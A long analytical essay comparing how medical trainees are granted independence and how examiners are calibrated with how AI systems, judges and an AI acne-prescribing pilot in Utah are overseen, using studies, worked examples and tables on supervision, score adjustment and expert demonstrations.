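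The evidence on experts' own work is thinner and mixed. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that a model wrote more accurate rubrics when it could see a reference answer, and the paper treats those answers as a stand-in for expert supervision. Bansal and colleagues had real experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades, and these explanations became a four-part rubric. Combining the rubric with a graded measure of search success produced rewards that differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass/fail reward, and improved search results by up to 6.7%. However, the graded measure may account for some of this gain.

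Tkachenko and colleagues, however, found that the physicians' answers supplied with HealthBench do not score highly on HealthBench's own physician-written criteria. The physicians may have written brief answers that would satisfy a patient, or they may have found it easier to list what an ideal answer needs than to write one. Either way, a developer who used those answers as anchors would set a different standard from one who used the criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues also tried turning the differences between a model's answer and an expert's into new criteria. These new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which could penalise other correct answers.

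*CARE* partly guards against this by letting the judge credit the model's answer when it is better. That safeguard depends on the judge recognising when a departure from the anchor is an improvement, which becomes harder as the model approaches or passes the expert. A direct test would be to run the same method with anchors from experts, from a stronger model and from the model itself, then have other experts compare the resulting answers without knowing which anchors were used for each.

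## How is independence granted in clinical training, and does the judgement stay calibrated?

After a model is trained, somebody has to decide what it may do without a check on each action. Hospitals make the same kind of decision about junior doctors, and medical educators call it entrustment. A supervisor entrusts a resident with a task when she lets him do it with less supervision than before. She decides one task at a time, so a resident might take patients' histories alone in his first month and still need a surgeon beside him for a bowel operation four years later.

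Olle ten Cate calls such a task an entrustable professional activity, and a trainee has one of his five levels of autonomy for each:

1. He may watch but not act.
2. He acts while the supervisor is in the room.
3. He acts without her in the room, but she can come quickly.
4. He acts without supervision.
5. He supervises others.

Up to level 3, a supervisor who has misjudged the trainee can often still rescue the patient. At level 4, she must predict how he will treat patients she will never see.

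### What does "I did not need to be there" measure?

Gofton, Dudek and colleagues (2012) built the *Ottawa Surgical Competency Operating Room Evaluation* (O-SCORE), one of the scales that measure how much the supervisor had to do. Its five points, from most to least help, are "I had to do", talking the resident through the operation, prompting the resident, staying in the room just in case, and "I did not need to be there". The Zwisch scale, also for surgery, has four points: show and tell, active help, passive help and supervision only.

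These scales avoid one problem from the mini-CEX interviews, in which doctors disagreed about what "satisfactory" meant. A surgeon knows whether she took over from the resident, even if she doesn't know what a typical third-year resident can do.

How much a supervising surgeon helps depends on her as well as on the resident. She takes over when she sees more danger than she will tolerate, and surgeons differ in how much they see and how much they tolerate. A very skilled surgeon may tolerate more, because she can repair a mistake that a less skilled colleague would have to prevent. If so, skilled supervisors would give higher scores on the O-SCORE, although skilled doctors gave lower ones on the mini-CEX. The score also depends on the patient, since a resident needs little help with an easy operation.

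Outside the operating theatre, a supervisor may do very little that she could report. *The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation of clinical skills* (Kogan, Hatala and colleagues, 2017) advises supervisors watching a consultation not to interrupt unless the trainee makes an egregious error. A supervisor who follows this advice stays silent through mediocre and good consultations alike. The paper lists as an open question whether entrustment scales are the best available approach, particularly in non-procedural specialties.

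A resident's level of independence can also differ from their level of skill. In *Readiness of US General Surgery Residents for Independent Practice*, George, Bohnen and colleagues (2017) had 444 surgeons rate both after 10,130 operations by 536 residents.

| Rating | First year of training | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| Performance "practice ready" or better, core operations | 12.3% | 77.1% |
| Passive help or supervision only, all operations | 15.1% | 65.7% |

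For five common core operations in the last six months of training, surgeons reported "supervision only" 33.3% of the time. The percentages cover different sets of operations, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. Still, surgeons seem to have judged many residents ready for practice without letting them operate almost alone. They may have had reasons unrelated to the resident, such as a full operating list or a hospital rule, and a low autonomy score doesn't show whether the surgeon had such a reason or doubted the resident's skill.

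### What happens when trainees get more say?

In *Influence and Information in Team Decisions*, David Chan, an economist and physician, studied how much each doctor on a hospital team influences decisions. On these teams, a junior trainee and a senior trainee look after patients together under a supervising physician. Chan found that influence is concentrated in the senior trainee. A trainee's influence jumps when they move from the junior role to the senior one, although their medical knowledge barely changes that day. How much a trainee's judgement counts therefore depends on their formal role as well as their knowledge.

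Chan (2020), in *Online Appendix for Influence and Information in Team Decisions*, measured influence by how much spending on patients varied with the identity of each doctor. The standard deviation was 16.6% for senior trainees and 7.3% for supervising physicians, so spending varied more with the senior trainee than with the supervisor, even though the supervisor was formally in charge. The comparison is fair because the hospital assigned patients and team members almost at random, and Chan's checks found no sign that some trainees got costlier patients.

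Chan found that trainees' spending converged little over the course of training, even though one might expect them to pick up their supervisors' habits. Some trainees had worked with senior colleagues who spent 17.5% to 23.4% more than other trainees' senior colleagues, but this didn't clearly raise their own spending. Trainees with higher test scores or better places on the programme's ranking list varied as much as the rest. Supervision therefore did not give these doctors a common standard, at least for spending. Differences in spending don't necessarily mean differences in quality, since two doctors can order different tests and treat their patients equally well.

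A randomised trial measured the effect of supervision on care more directly. In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety, and Resident Education*, Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) had 22 senior doctors supervise in two ways, in random order. The doctors either left the team to do its daily rounds of established patients alone, which was the standard arrangement, or supervised more closely by joining those rounds.

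| | Standard supervision | Closer supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Minutes that interns spoke during rounds | 64 | 55 |

The point estimate was a 15% reduction in errors with closer supervision. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but the trial was too small to rule out a benefit of that size. Closer supervision more clearly reduced participation. Interns spoke less with a senior doctor present, and both interns and residents felt less autonomous. The senior doctors also rated the quality of care higher when they had joined the rounds. They may have been right, but people tend to think well of work they took part in, so their ratings are weak evidence that patients were better off.

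In surgery, the best recent evidence comes from American veterans' hospitals, which record whether the supervising surgeon took part in each operation. *Association Between Operative Autonomy of Surgical Residents and Patient Outcomes* (2022) and *Association of Resident Independence With Short-term Clinical Outcome in Core General Surgery Procedures* (2023) both found no increase in deaths or complications when residents operated without the supervisor at the table, after adjusting for differences between patients.

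The supervisors chose which operations to hand over. They could see things that a database doesn't record, such as how calm the resident looked or how much scar tissue the patient had, and they presumably kept the riskiest cases. The results therefore support the choices these supervisors made, but don't show that a hospital could hand over twice as many operations and get the same outcomes. None of this research follows residents long enough to show whether more independence in training makes them better doctors afterwards, which is the main argument for granting it.

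### Do supervisors' ratings predict later care?

A supervisor's rating should help predict how the trainee will perform without supervision. In the United States, each residency programme has a committee that regularly rates residents on national scales called Milestones. At the end of training, most doctors also take a certification examination, which is marked with the same answer key for everyone.

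In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (JAMA, 2024), Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through about 455,000 hospital stays by older patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme. Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8.0% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days than patients whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter. Milestone ratings had no significant association with either outcome.

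About 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so an 8.0% relative reduction is roughly one death fewer for every 360 patients. This small difference in each patient's risk adds up to a large one across a health system. The study is observational, and high-scoring doctors may differ from the others in ways besides knowledge.

The finding overturns the earlier view of Jewell, Kraut and colleagues (2022), who reviewed measures of residents' success in *Metrics of Resident Achievement for Defining Program Aims* and reported that standardised examinations had not been shown to track the care patients receive. They were also wary of ratings by senior doctors, which are open to bias, though these had predicted later success within residency.

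*Association of Surgical Resident Competency Ratings With Patient Outcomes* (2023) found no link between the ratings general surgeons received at the end of training and their patients' outcomes, including complications, early in the surgeons' careers.

The ratings did predict a different outcome, patient complaints. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) found that doctors with low ratings for professionalism and communication later received more complaints. Supervisors and nurses see how a resident talks to people every day, but one resident's effect on mortality is almost impossible to see. At a death rate of 3.5%, a doctor who treats 200 patients would expect seven deaths, and an 8% difference due to skill would change that total by about half a death.

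A sound judgement might also fail to predict outcomes for other reasons. Programmes hold back residents they consider unsafe, so the worst performers never enter the data. If a committee gives nearly every graduate the level that means "ready for unsupervised practice", the ratings vary too little to predict much. And a 4 from one hospital may mean the same as a 3 from another. The examination avoids this last problem because all candidates are marked against the same key. That doesn't mean a supervisor could use an examination score to decide whether to leave a resident alone with a bleeding patient.

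### Does the standard hold still?

Examiners' calibration can also drift over time. The Keele study's mixed evidence of this came from a single session. In *Examiners are most lenient at the start of a two-day OSCE*, Hope and Cameron (2015) report that scores declined over a longer period.

Ratings usually rise over years of training, as they did for the surgical residents. Most of that rise must be real, since residents do learn to operate. But raters know which year a resident is in, and this can push a score either way. If a resident doesn't improve between his second and third years, a supervisor who compares him with others in his year will give him a lower score, because his peers have moved ahead. A supervisor who thinks third-year residents should work with less help will help him less, then record that he needed less help and give him a higher score. His score stays the same only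 if the supervisor holds him to a fixed standard.

Some schools deliberately tie an examination's pass mark to the year group's performance. *A standard setting method with the best performing students as point of reference* (Cohen-Schotanus and van der Vleuten, 2010) sets the pass mark at a fixed share of the score of the student at the 95th percentile. With a share of 60%, and ignoring the paper's correction for guessing, the pass mark is 54 if that student scores 90 one year and 48 if the student at the same percentile scores 80 the next. The lower mark is fair if the second examination was harder. If the second group of students was weaker, the school has lowered its standard by six points without changing its rule. The school can't tell which happened from the scores alone, and would need some questions that both year groups answered.

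Supervision scales are harder still to check for drift. An examiner can re-score an old video to see whether her standard has moved. A surgeon can't re-score how much she had to step in during a past operation, because the score records what she did at the time. If she has just had a serious complication, she may take over sooner for a while, and the residents she works with will appear to have got worse. Another surgeon could rate recordings of the operations, but he would be measuring the quality of the work rather than how much she had to step in.

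### The feedback gap

Supervisors might correct their own judgement if they saw its results. They see only some of them.

Suppose a supervisor has to decide which of 100 residents may do a procedure alone. In fact, 80 are ready and 20 are not. For simplicity, assume that those who are ready always succeed and the others soon fail.

| | Ready | Not ready | What she finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| She releases 50 | 48 | 2 | 48 succeed, 2 fail |
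| She holds back 50 | 32 | 18 | Nothing |

The supervisor concludes from the residents she released that she is right 96% of the time. Counting the residents she held back, she was right 66% of the time, about the 48 she released who were ready and the 18 she held back who were not. Nearly two-thirds of those she held back were ready but had no chance to show it. If she had released nobody, she would have had no failures and no reason to change. She sees complications when she trusts residents too much but gets no evidence when she is too cautious, so experience tends to make her more cautious whether or not she should be.

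Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It also affects judges who decide on bail, because they learn what a defendant does on release only if they release him. Comparing decision-makers can recover part of the missing information. Suppose a more lenient colleague faces a similar group of 100 residents and releases 80, of whom 5 fail. If she releases everyone the stricter supervisor would have, then 3 of the extra 30 residents failed and the other 27 were ready. The stricter supervisor learns that she could have released 30 more of her own residents and expected about 3 to fail, but she still knows nothing about the last 20. The comparison requires that the two groups are similar, as they would be if a hospital assigned residents to supervisors at random, and that both supervisors rank residents in much the same way.

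A supervisor's interventions create a different gap. Suppose a resident operating alone would seriously injure a patient in 10 of 100 operations. He does the same 100 operations once with a supervisor who is quick to intervene and once with one who is slow.

| | Quick supervisor | Slow supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over and prevents an injury | 9 | 4 |
| Takes over when he would have coped | 6 | 0 |
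| Patients injured | 1 | 6 |
| Operations he finishes without help | 85 | 96 |

A hospital that judged the resident by injuries would think he was much safer with the quick supervisor (1%) than with the slow one (6%). If it judged him by how often he needed help, he would seem more independent with the slow one. Neither measure gives the 10% that matters for deciding whether to leave him alone.

The quick supervisor can't work out the 10% from what she remembers. She took over 15 times and one patient was injured, so the true figure could be from 1% to 16%, depending on how many of her interventions were necessary. She could narrow the range by asking the resident what he is about to do before she takes over, or by letting him finish the same situation on a simulator. Supervisors often have less evidence than this. Kogan and colleagues note that many judge a resident's skill with patients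 from how well he presents the case afterwards. They warn strongly against basing high-stakes decisions on too few observations, by too few raters, over too short a time.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began letting an AI system prescribe acne treatments in Utah with progressively less checking by doctors. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from topical treatments that doctors have approved in advance, and it doesn't handle severe acne. The state has waived certain rules for the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months, specifies that the waiver is not an endorsement, and forbids the company to disclaim legal liability for harm from the system's outputs.

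Oversight loosens in three stages, but published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's description, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different one.

| Stage | ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient gets it | One doctor does |
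| Up to 500 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | A doctor reviews cases afterwards, daily |
| After that | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation | A doctor reviews a sample each week |

In ten Cate's terms, the system starts near level 2 and ends close to level 4. Moving to the next stage depends on more than the counts. According to the company's description in ABC News, the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, and moving on also requires 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

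A fixed count has advantages over a supervisor's judgement. It doesn't depend on who does the reviewing, a run of weak cases can't shift it, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. It also prevents anyone from holding the system at the first stage indefinitely out of vague unease. But a count measures exposure rather than skill, and Jewell and colleagues cite evidence that the number of operations a surgical resident has logged does not by itself show that he is competent. A supervisor can also hold a resident back until she has seen him handle a difficult patient, whereas 100 consecutive acne patients may include no difficult ones. If one patient in 200 has a condition that looks like acne but needs different treatment, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include no such case, and an 8% chance that the first 500 don't.

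The agreement target is also a rough filter at this sample size. Suppose the company calculates the agreement rate over the first 100 patients, with one verdict for each.

| True rate of agreement with doctors | Chance of reaching 95 out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 96% | 79% |

The company says agreement in earlier real cases was above 96%. A system that good would still miss the target about one time in five, and a system two points below the target would meet it more than one time in four. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Serious harm from acne creams is rare, so almost any system would pass.

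Acne treatments usually take longer than four weeks to show their full effect, so the doctors approve most prescriptions before anyone knows whether they worked. They also see the system's proposal before giving their verdict, and AI judges that saw an earlier verdict on the same work tended to move towards it. A better test would have some doctors choose a treatment from the photographs and questionnaire alone, then compare their choices with the system's. The doctors aren't fully independent of the company, since ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the company's chief medical adviser is one of the doctors overseeing the pilot. The pilot agreement does allow the company to share data with outside auditors vetted by the state.

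The pilot has one advantage over an operating theatre, because the system finishes its prescription before a doctor changes it and the original decision stays on record. A surgeon who takes the scalpel from a resident never finds out what the resident would have done next. Part of the feedback gap remains, because when a doctor changes a prescription, the patient gets only the doctor's treatment, and nobody learns whether the system's choice would have worked as well.

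The gap widens again once the doctors review only a sample. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are seriously wrong. A random 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of the two. The company's promise to review every side effect helps with errors that patients notice, such as a severe rash, but not with an acne cream that does nothing because the patient never had acne. The company can also replace the model behind the app overnight, whereas a resident who has reached level 4 remains the same person. An update that changes how the system chooses treatments would weaken the evidence from the first 500 patients, and a careful regulator would restart at least part of the count.

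## Can training or shared reference videos restore a clinical examiner's standard?

A medical school can try to give its examiners a common standard by training them before an exam. It can also measure how strict each group of examiners was and correct the scores afterwards. In both cases, many examiners score the same recorded performances.

The usual method is frame-of-reference training, in which examiners watch a recorded performance and score it on their own. They then see the score an expert panel agreed on, usually with the panel's reasons, and discuss why theirs differed. After a few recordings at different levels, they should have a similar idea of what a pass looks like. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of training for OSCEs and similar exams. Nearly all the attempts to align examiners'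 scores used this method, with inconsistent results.

### What does training change?

A randomised trial from 1992 tested two simpler aids, a structured form and a video on how to evaluate well. In *How well do internal medicine faculty members evaluate the clinical skills*, Noel, Herbers and colleagues had 203 doctors at 12 hospitals watch a recording of one of two residents assessing a new patient. Doctors with an open-ended form recorded only 30% of the resident's strengths and weaknesses. Those with the structured form, which prompted them for detailed observations, recorded at least 60%. Some of the doctors with the structured form had also watched the video on evaluation, but this didn't make them more accurate.

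The doctors noticed more but still disagreed about the residents' overall clinical skills. For one resident, 31% of the doctors rated those skills unsatisfactory or marginal, and 69% rated them satisfactory or superior. For the other, the split was 48% to 52%.

In 2004, Holmboe and colleagues ran a trial with 40 faculty members in 16 residency programmes, assigning whole programmes to training or no training. The trained doctors felt more comfortable observing residents and gave lower scores. But training had little effect on the range of their scores, as Yeates, Edwards and colleagues note in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (2026).

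Thampy and colleagues describe another study, in which 21 doctors scored videos of 242 students. Some of the doctors had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier. Those doctors became stricter, but their scores were no closer to an expert panel's.

Cook, Dupras and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of rater training on reliability and accuracy of mini-CEX scores*, found that a training workshop improved neither agreement nor accuracy, though the doctors' confidence rose from 3.8 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. When the doctors rated real consultations, the intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the trainees rather than from disagreement and error) rose from 0.18 before the workshop to 0.34 after it. But the typical error in a score stayed about the same. The correlation probably rose because the trainees in the second period differed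 more from one another, which would not show whether the doctors had become better judges.

Frame-of-reference training also had no significant effect in a trial in which 47 surgeons rated trainees' suturing and knot-tying (Maniar, *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*).

The more encouraging results mostly come from longer training. In a 2023 trial, Kogan and colleagues tested how six hours of training over three months affected doctors' entrustment ratings and written comments. Yeates and colleagues describe the result as a moderate reduction in the variability between assessors. In another 2023 trial, described by Thampy and colleagues, 36 physical therapists scored videos of a physical examination. Those who took part in two 90-minute discussions were closer to the agreed scores than the others, and still were a month later. Therapists who were already accurate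 did not improve. However, Thampy and colleagues found no consistent link between the length of training and its effect. In one early study, two and a half hours of training worked no better than half an hour or none.

### Two videos just before the exam

Since a few minutes of video could distort an examiner's standard in the contrast experiments, the right video might be a quicker way to correct it. Yeates and colleagues tested this with 171 examiners from 12 UK medical schools. One group first scored two videos of students discussing asthma treatment with a patient, one performance borderline and the other excellent. After each video, they saw the panel's score and reasons, and at the end they discussed both videos. This preparation took about 35 minutes. The group then scored two new videos of the same task, one borderline and one good. The control group scored the new videos without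 any preparation.

The preparation didn't reduce the overall variability of the scores or bring them closer to the panel's. It did make examiners more likely to fail the student in the new borderline video, as the panel had (37% of prepared examiners, compared with 21% of the control group). The prepared examiners also failed the good student, whom the panel had passed, more often (10 of 87 examiners, compared with 5 of 84), though this difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the odds of failing roughly doubled for both students, as they would if the preparation had made examiners more willing to fail students in general.

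Yeates and colleagues also report that among examiners whose first score was far from the average, those who had been prepared varied less on the borderline video. The design may have exaggerated this benefit. The first video that prepared examiners scored was apparently one of the practice videos, while the control group's was one of the two videos used to measure the result. Examiners selected for an extreme score on one video usually score less extremely on a different one, even without training.

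### Correcting the scores afterwards

A large medical school runs several copies of the same OSCE at once, each with its own students and examiners. If one group of examiners gives lower scores, its students may be weaker or the examiners may be stricter, and the scores alone can't show which. *Developing a video‐based method to compare and adjust examiner effects* (Yeates, Cope and Hawarden, 2019) introduced a way to separate the two, Video-based Examiner Score Comparison and Adjustment (VESCA).

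1. The school films a few volunteer students at every station of the real exam.
2. Examiners score their live students as usual. They also score a few films of the station they examined, and examiners from every group score the same films.
3. A statistical model uses the film scores to estimate how strict each group is, then adjusts every student's score for the group that examined them.

Most of the studies use a many-facet Rasch model, which can be written as

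log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = ability − difficulty − strictness − Fₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that a student gets k marks at a station, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of one mark fewer. The first three terms on the right are the student's ability, the station's difficulty and the examiner group's strictness. Fₖ is how hard it is to get from k − 1 marks to k.

The following example uses simple subtraction instead. An exam with a maximum of 27 marks and a pass mark of 16.5 takes place at two sites, North and South.

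| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for live students | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Average score for the shared films | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Adjustment to each live score | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Adjusted average for live students | 19.5 | 16.5 |

The sites look identical in the live scores, but the films show that South's examiners are three marks more lenient, so North's students must be about three marks better. Adjusting for this raises a North student's score from 15.5 to 17, which is a pass, and lowers a South student's score from 17.5 to 16, which is a fail.

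Li's check for drift in AI judges works on the same principle, but it relies on human labels, while VESCA does not require an agreed score for its videos.

### How much do examiners differ?

*Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2021) used VESCA on the Keele exam in which a later analysis found no contrast effect. *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* (Yeates, Maluf and colleagues, 2023) studied another Keele exam, at two hospitals about 37 miles apart. *Inter-school variations in the standard of examiners’ graduation-level OSCE judgements* (Yeates, Maluf and colleagues, 2024) compared four medical schools, one from each UK nation, that ran the same practice exam.

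| Exam | Students | Largest gap between examiner groups (marks out of 27) | Students who would change between pass and fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keele, one site | 113 | 1.9 | 1 to 18, depending on the pass mark |
| Keele, two sites | 126 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Four schools | 87 | 4.1 | 17 |

The number of students who change category depends heavily on how many are near the pass mark. In the two-site exam, few students were near it and only one changed category, although 27% moved up or down the class ranking by at least a tenth of its length. The two hospitals differed by only about 0.4 marks, while groups of examiners within one of the hospitals differed by far more.

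In the four-school exam, examiners at the most lenient school gave the same films 3.4 marks more on average than those at the strictest. Adjusting the marks would have cut failures at the strictest school from 9 of 23 students to 2, and raised them at the most lenient from none to 5. Total failures would have changed only from 13 to 14, so the problem would not have been visible in the overall failure rate.

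The exam was voluntary and didn't count towards anyone's degree, which may have affected how students performed and how examiners marked. The 2026 trial found no significant difference in average scores between its 12 schools. But it covered a single station, and one school supplied only two examiners, so it could have missed real differences.

### When does adjustment make scores more accurate?

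In a real exam, nobody knows the score a student truly deserved, so Yeates and McCray (2024) used simulated exams in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*. They set the true scores, added examiners' strictness and random error, applied VESCA, and repeated each version 1,000 times. The table shows the results for 12 stations, four films per examiner and 80% of examiners taking part.

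| Gap between two schools' examiners | Average error before adjustment (marks) | Average error after | Students whose scores became more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.59 | 49% |
| 5% of the scale (about 1 mark) | 0.71 | 0.59 | 59% |
| 10% (about 2 marks) | 1.06 | 0.59 | 75% |
| 20% (about 4 marks) | 2.00 | 0.59 | 92% |

The error after adjustment is the same in every row. Adjustment removes the gap between the schools, but random variation in the marking remains, and the model adds error when it estimates strictness. Adjustment therefore helps only when the gap outweighs the error it adds.

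When there was no gap, adjustment reduced the error by only 6%, even with eight films and every examiner taking part. With two films and half the examiners, it increased the error by 22%. In an exam with 18 stations, the original scores were already fairly accurate, and adjustment increased their error by 42%.

Yeates and McCray advise schools to keep the original scores and work on training when the films show a gap of 5–10%, and to consider adjusting the scores when the gap is 10–20%. At 5%, adjustment would still reduce the average error by 17%, but it would make the scores of about four in ten students less accurate. A school would find that hard to defend to a student who failed as a result.

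These results cast doubt on some of the changes in category above. The simulation took its settings from the one-site Keele exam. If the first row of the table describes that exam, adjusting its scores would have made about half of them less accurate, so the students' new categories weren't necessarily correct. The case for adjustment is stronger in the four-school exam, where the gap between schools was 16% of the scale. That exam had only six stations, but in simulations with six, adjustment made 67% of scores more accurate when the gap was 10% and 85% when it was 20%.

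The choice of films can also change a student's adjustment considerably. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, re-analysed the one-site Keele exam using only two of the four films for each station and compared the adjustments with those from the other two. The correlation was between 0.41 and 0.62, depending on how they paired the films. Using three films instead of all four made much less difference, with a typical correlation of 0.93.

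A developer could reduce this problem for an AI judge by having it score hundreds of reference items, a task that would take an examiner weeks. The developer would still need items that resemble the work the judge normally scores.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Examiners who give the same performance similar scores agree, but they are accurate only if those scores are close to what the performance deserves. Comparing scores on VESCA's films can show that South is more lenient than North, but not which site is right. In the example, the school moved both sites' scores to the midpoint. If both sites had been three marks too lenient, their film scores would have matched, and the model would not have adjusted any scores.

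Frame-of-reference training supplies a standard from outside the group, but the experts who set it may disagree. For the 2026 trial, 11 senior examiners from nine medical schools scored the videos separately, discussed their reasons and then revised their scores. The panel's scores for the borderline video used to test examiners ranged from 10 to 21 out of 27, and the average, 15, became the agreed score. The 171 examiners in the trial gave the same video an average of 18.3, and 71% of them passed the student. When the preparation led more examiners to fail this student, it brought them closer to the panel's verdict, which Yeates and colleagues acknowledge is open to debate.

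Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, note that researchers can treat differences between examiners as error or as legitimate differences of expert opinion. An examiner who rejects the panel's score may therefore be stubborn or may have a point. In their interviews with 16 examiners, which Thampy and colleagues summarise, some examiners adjusted their standard to match the benchmark. Others dismissed it, particularly when they found the reasons unconvincing. Examiners also engaged less with a video when they already knew the panel's score, which is a reason to have them score first.

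A school can rely less on a panel's impression by scripting the performances. *Standardized examinees* describes students trained to give or leave out particular answers, so that their checklist marks were known in advance. Examiners recognised the excellent performances every time, but they called the borderline performances borderline only six times and judged the rest poor. The students found borderline roles harder to play, and some left out more than the script required or let the examiner draw extra answers out of them. Even with a perfect script, the standard still depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the checklist and set its pass mark.

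Researchers could get better evidence of accuracy by following students into practice and checking whether those passed by trained examiners gave their patients better care. Only one of the 20 studies that Thampy and colleagues reviewed measured anything besides scores and examiners' opinions, and that was whether examiners prompted students less.

Examiners who learn the correct standard for one task may not apply it correctly to another. The 2026 trial's videos all showed the same asthma consultation, so its results may not apply to a physical examination or a practical procedure. VESCA covers every station, but recent studies used only three or four films of each. It also treats each group of examiners as equally strict with all students. If a group is harsh only with weak students, films of average students won't show this, and the students most likely to fail will get too small a correction.

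## When do trusted demonstrations do harm?

A reference video can help examiners even if the performance in it is mediocre, because it only has to show where on the scale that performance belongs. The quality of trusted work matters more when developers train an agent to copy it, grade the agent by its resemblance to it, or penalise the agent for departing from it, because the agent can then take on the demonstrator's limits.

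### When the model passes the expert

Physicians' answers to health questions can score lower than a model's, though they seem an obvious source of trusted demonstrations. OpenAI compared the two for HealthBench in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians working without AI got the lowest scores. Physicians who edited the answers of models from September 2024 improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored those of physicians.

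Editing might still have improved some of those answers, since an answer can score higher than a physician's and still contain a mistake that a physician would notice. The scores also partly reflect style. Physicians don't usually write chat messages to patients, and HealthBench gives most of its weight to what an answer includes, which favours long answers.

In two comparisons from 2026, models outperformed physicians. The first used HealthBench Professional, a harder test of clinical work such as consultations and documentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version with tools for medical work. In the second, reported in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026),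 a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians. The panel also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. Because physicians judged these responses, a grading checklist can't explain the result, though physicians may also favor long answers.

If models answer better than physicians, physicians' corrections may do harm too. According to Physicians Practice (2026), an essay in the medical journal JAMA about medical care in general predicts that people who correct a consistently superior AI will make its performance worse. The essay cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI, at least 20 of them in medicine, according to Medical Economics. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla co-wrote the essay. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who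 should make clinical decisions* cites a survey in which physicians preferred AI as an assistant. The essay's claim concerns averages, so some corrections could still help, but a developer can no longer assume that the physician's version is better.

A judge that grades answers by their similarity to an expert's makes that assumption. Suppose the expert's answer deserves a 6, and the judge deducts a point for each point of difference in quality. An answer that deserves an 8 then gets the same score as one that deserves a 4, and training pulls a model that has reached 8 back towards 6. This can happen even if the judge compares the answers perfectly. Similarly, a judge that graded AlphaGo's Move 37 by its resemblance to top players' choices would have marked it down.

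Asking the judge which answer is better, instead of how similar the two answers are, removes this ceiling if the judge can recognise the improvement. Developers can also have experts review answers instead of writing them, since people can often recognise better work than they can produce. OpenAI reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses from its models, and that their comments become scoring criteria. Developers can still use an old answer as a fixed item for checking whether a judge has drifted.

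### Good outcomes, poor steps

A successful demonstration can still contain steps that nobody should copy. Suppose the web shop records the expert's repair of the checkout page, including two pointless server restarts and an hour spent reading the wrong log. An agent trained to imitate the whole recording learns these wasted steps along with the repair.

Zhang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision*, grades the steps of a demonstration one at a time. The student is a program that controls a robot arm from camera images. After missing an object, it may carry on towards the destination with an empty gripper, because its original demonstrations didn't teach it to recover. Zhang's method adds that lesson:

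1. An auditing model finds where a failed attempt went wrong and picks a moment to step in.
2. A teacher, which is a general-purpose AI model that can write and run short programs, takes over from that moment and repairs the problem.
3. The student continues from where the teacher stopped. If it can't make progress, the teacher returns to that point and demonstrates more.
4. An evaluator grades each of the teacher's actions 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Only unbroken stretches of at least five actions graded 0.75 or higher become training examples.

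The student's trial run guards against an expert's standard misleading a novice, because the demonstration has to end in a situation the student can continue from. The evaluator judges each action from the situation in which the teacher took it, so backing away after a clumsy approach can earn a high grade even though the approach doesn't.

The teacher's 27 accepted demonstrations contained 3,974 actions, and 2,095 of them (53%) passed this filter. The rest also came from successful repairs, but they were too poor to copy, too hard to grade, or in stretches that were too short.

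| Student | Successes in 100 scenes |
|---|---|
| At the start | 77 |
| After more training on the original demonstrations | 78 |
| After the same amount of training with repairs added | 88 |

Compared with the extra training alone, adding the repairs turned 18 failures into successes and eight successes into failures. If the repairs made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7.6% of the time. Zhang also trained each version only once.

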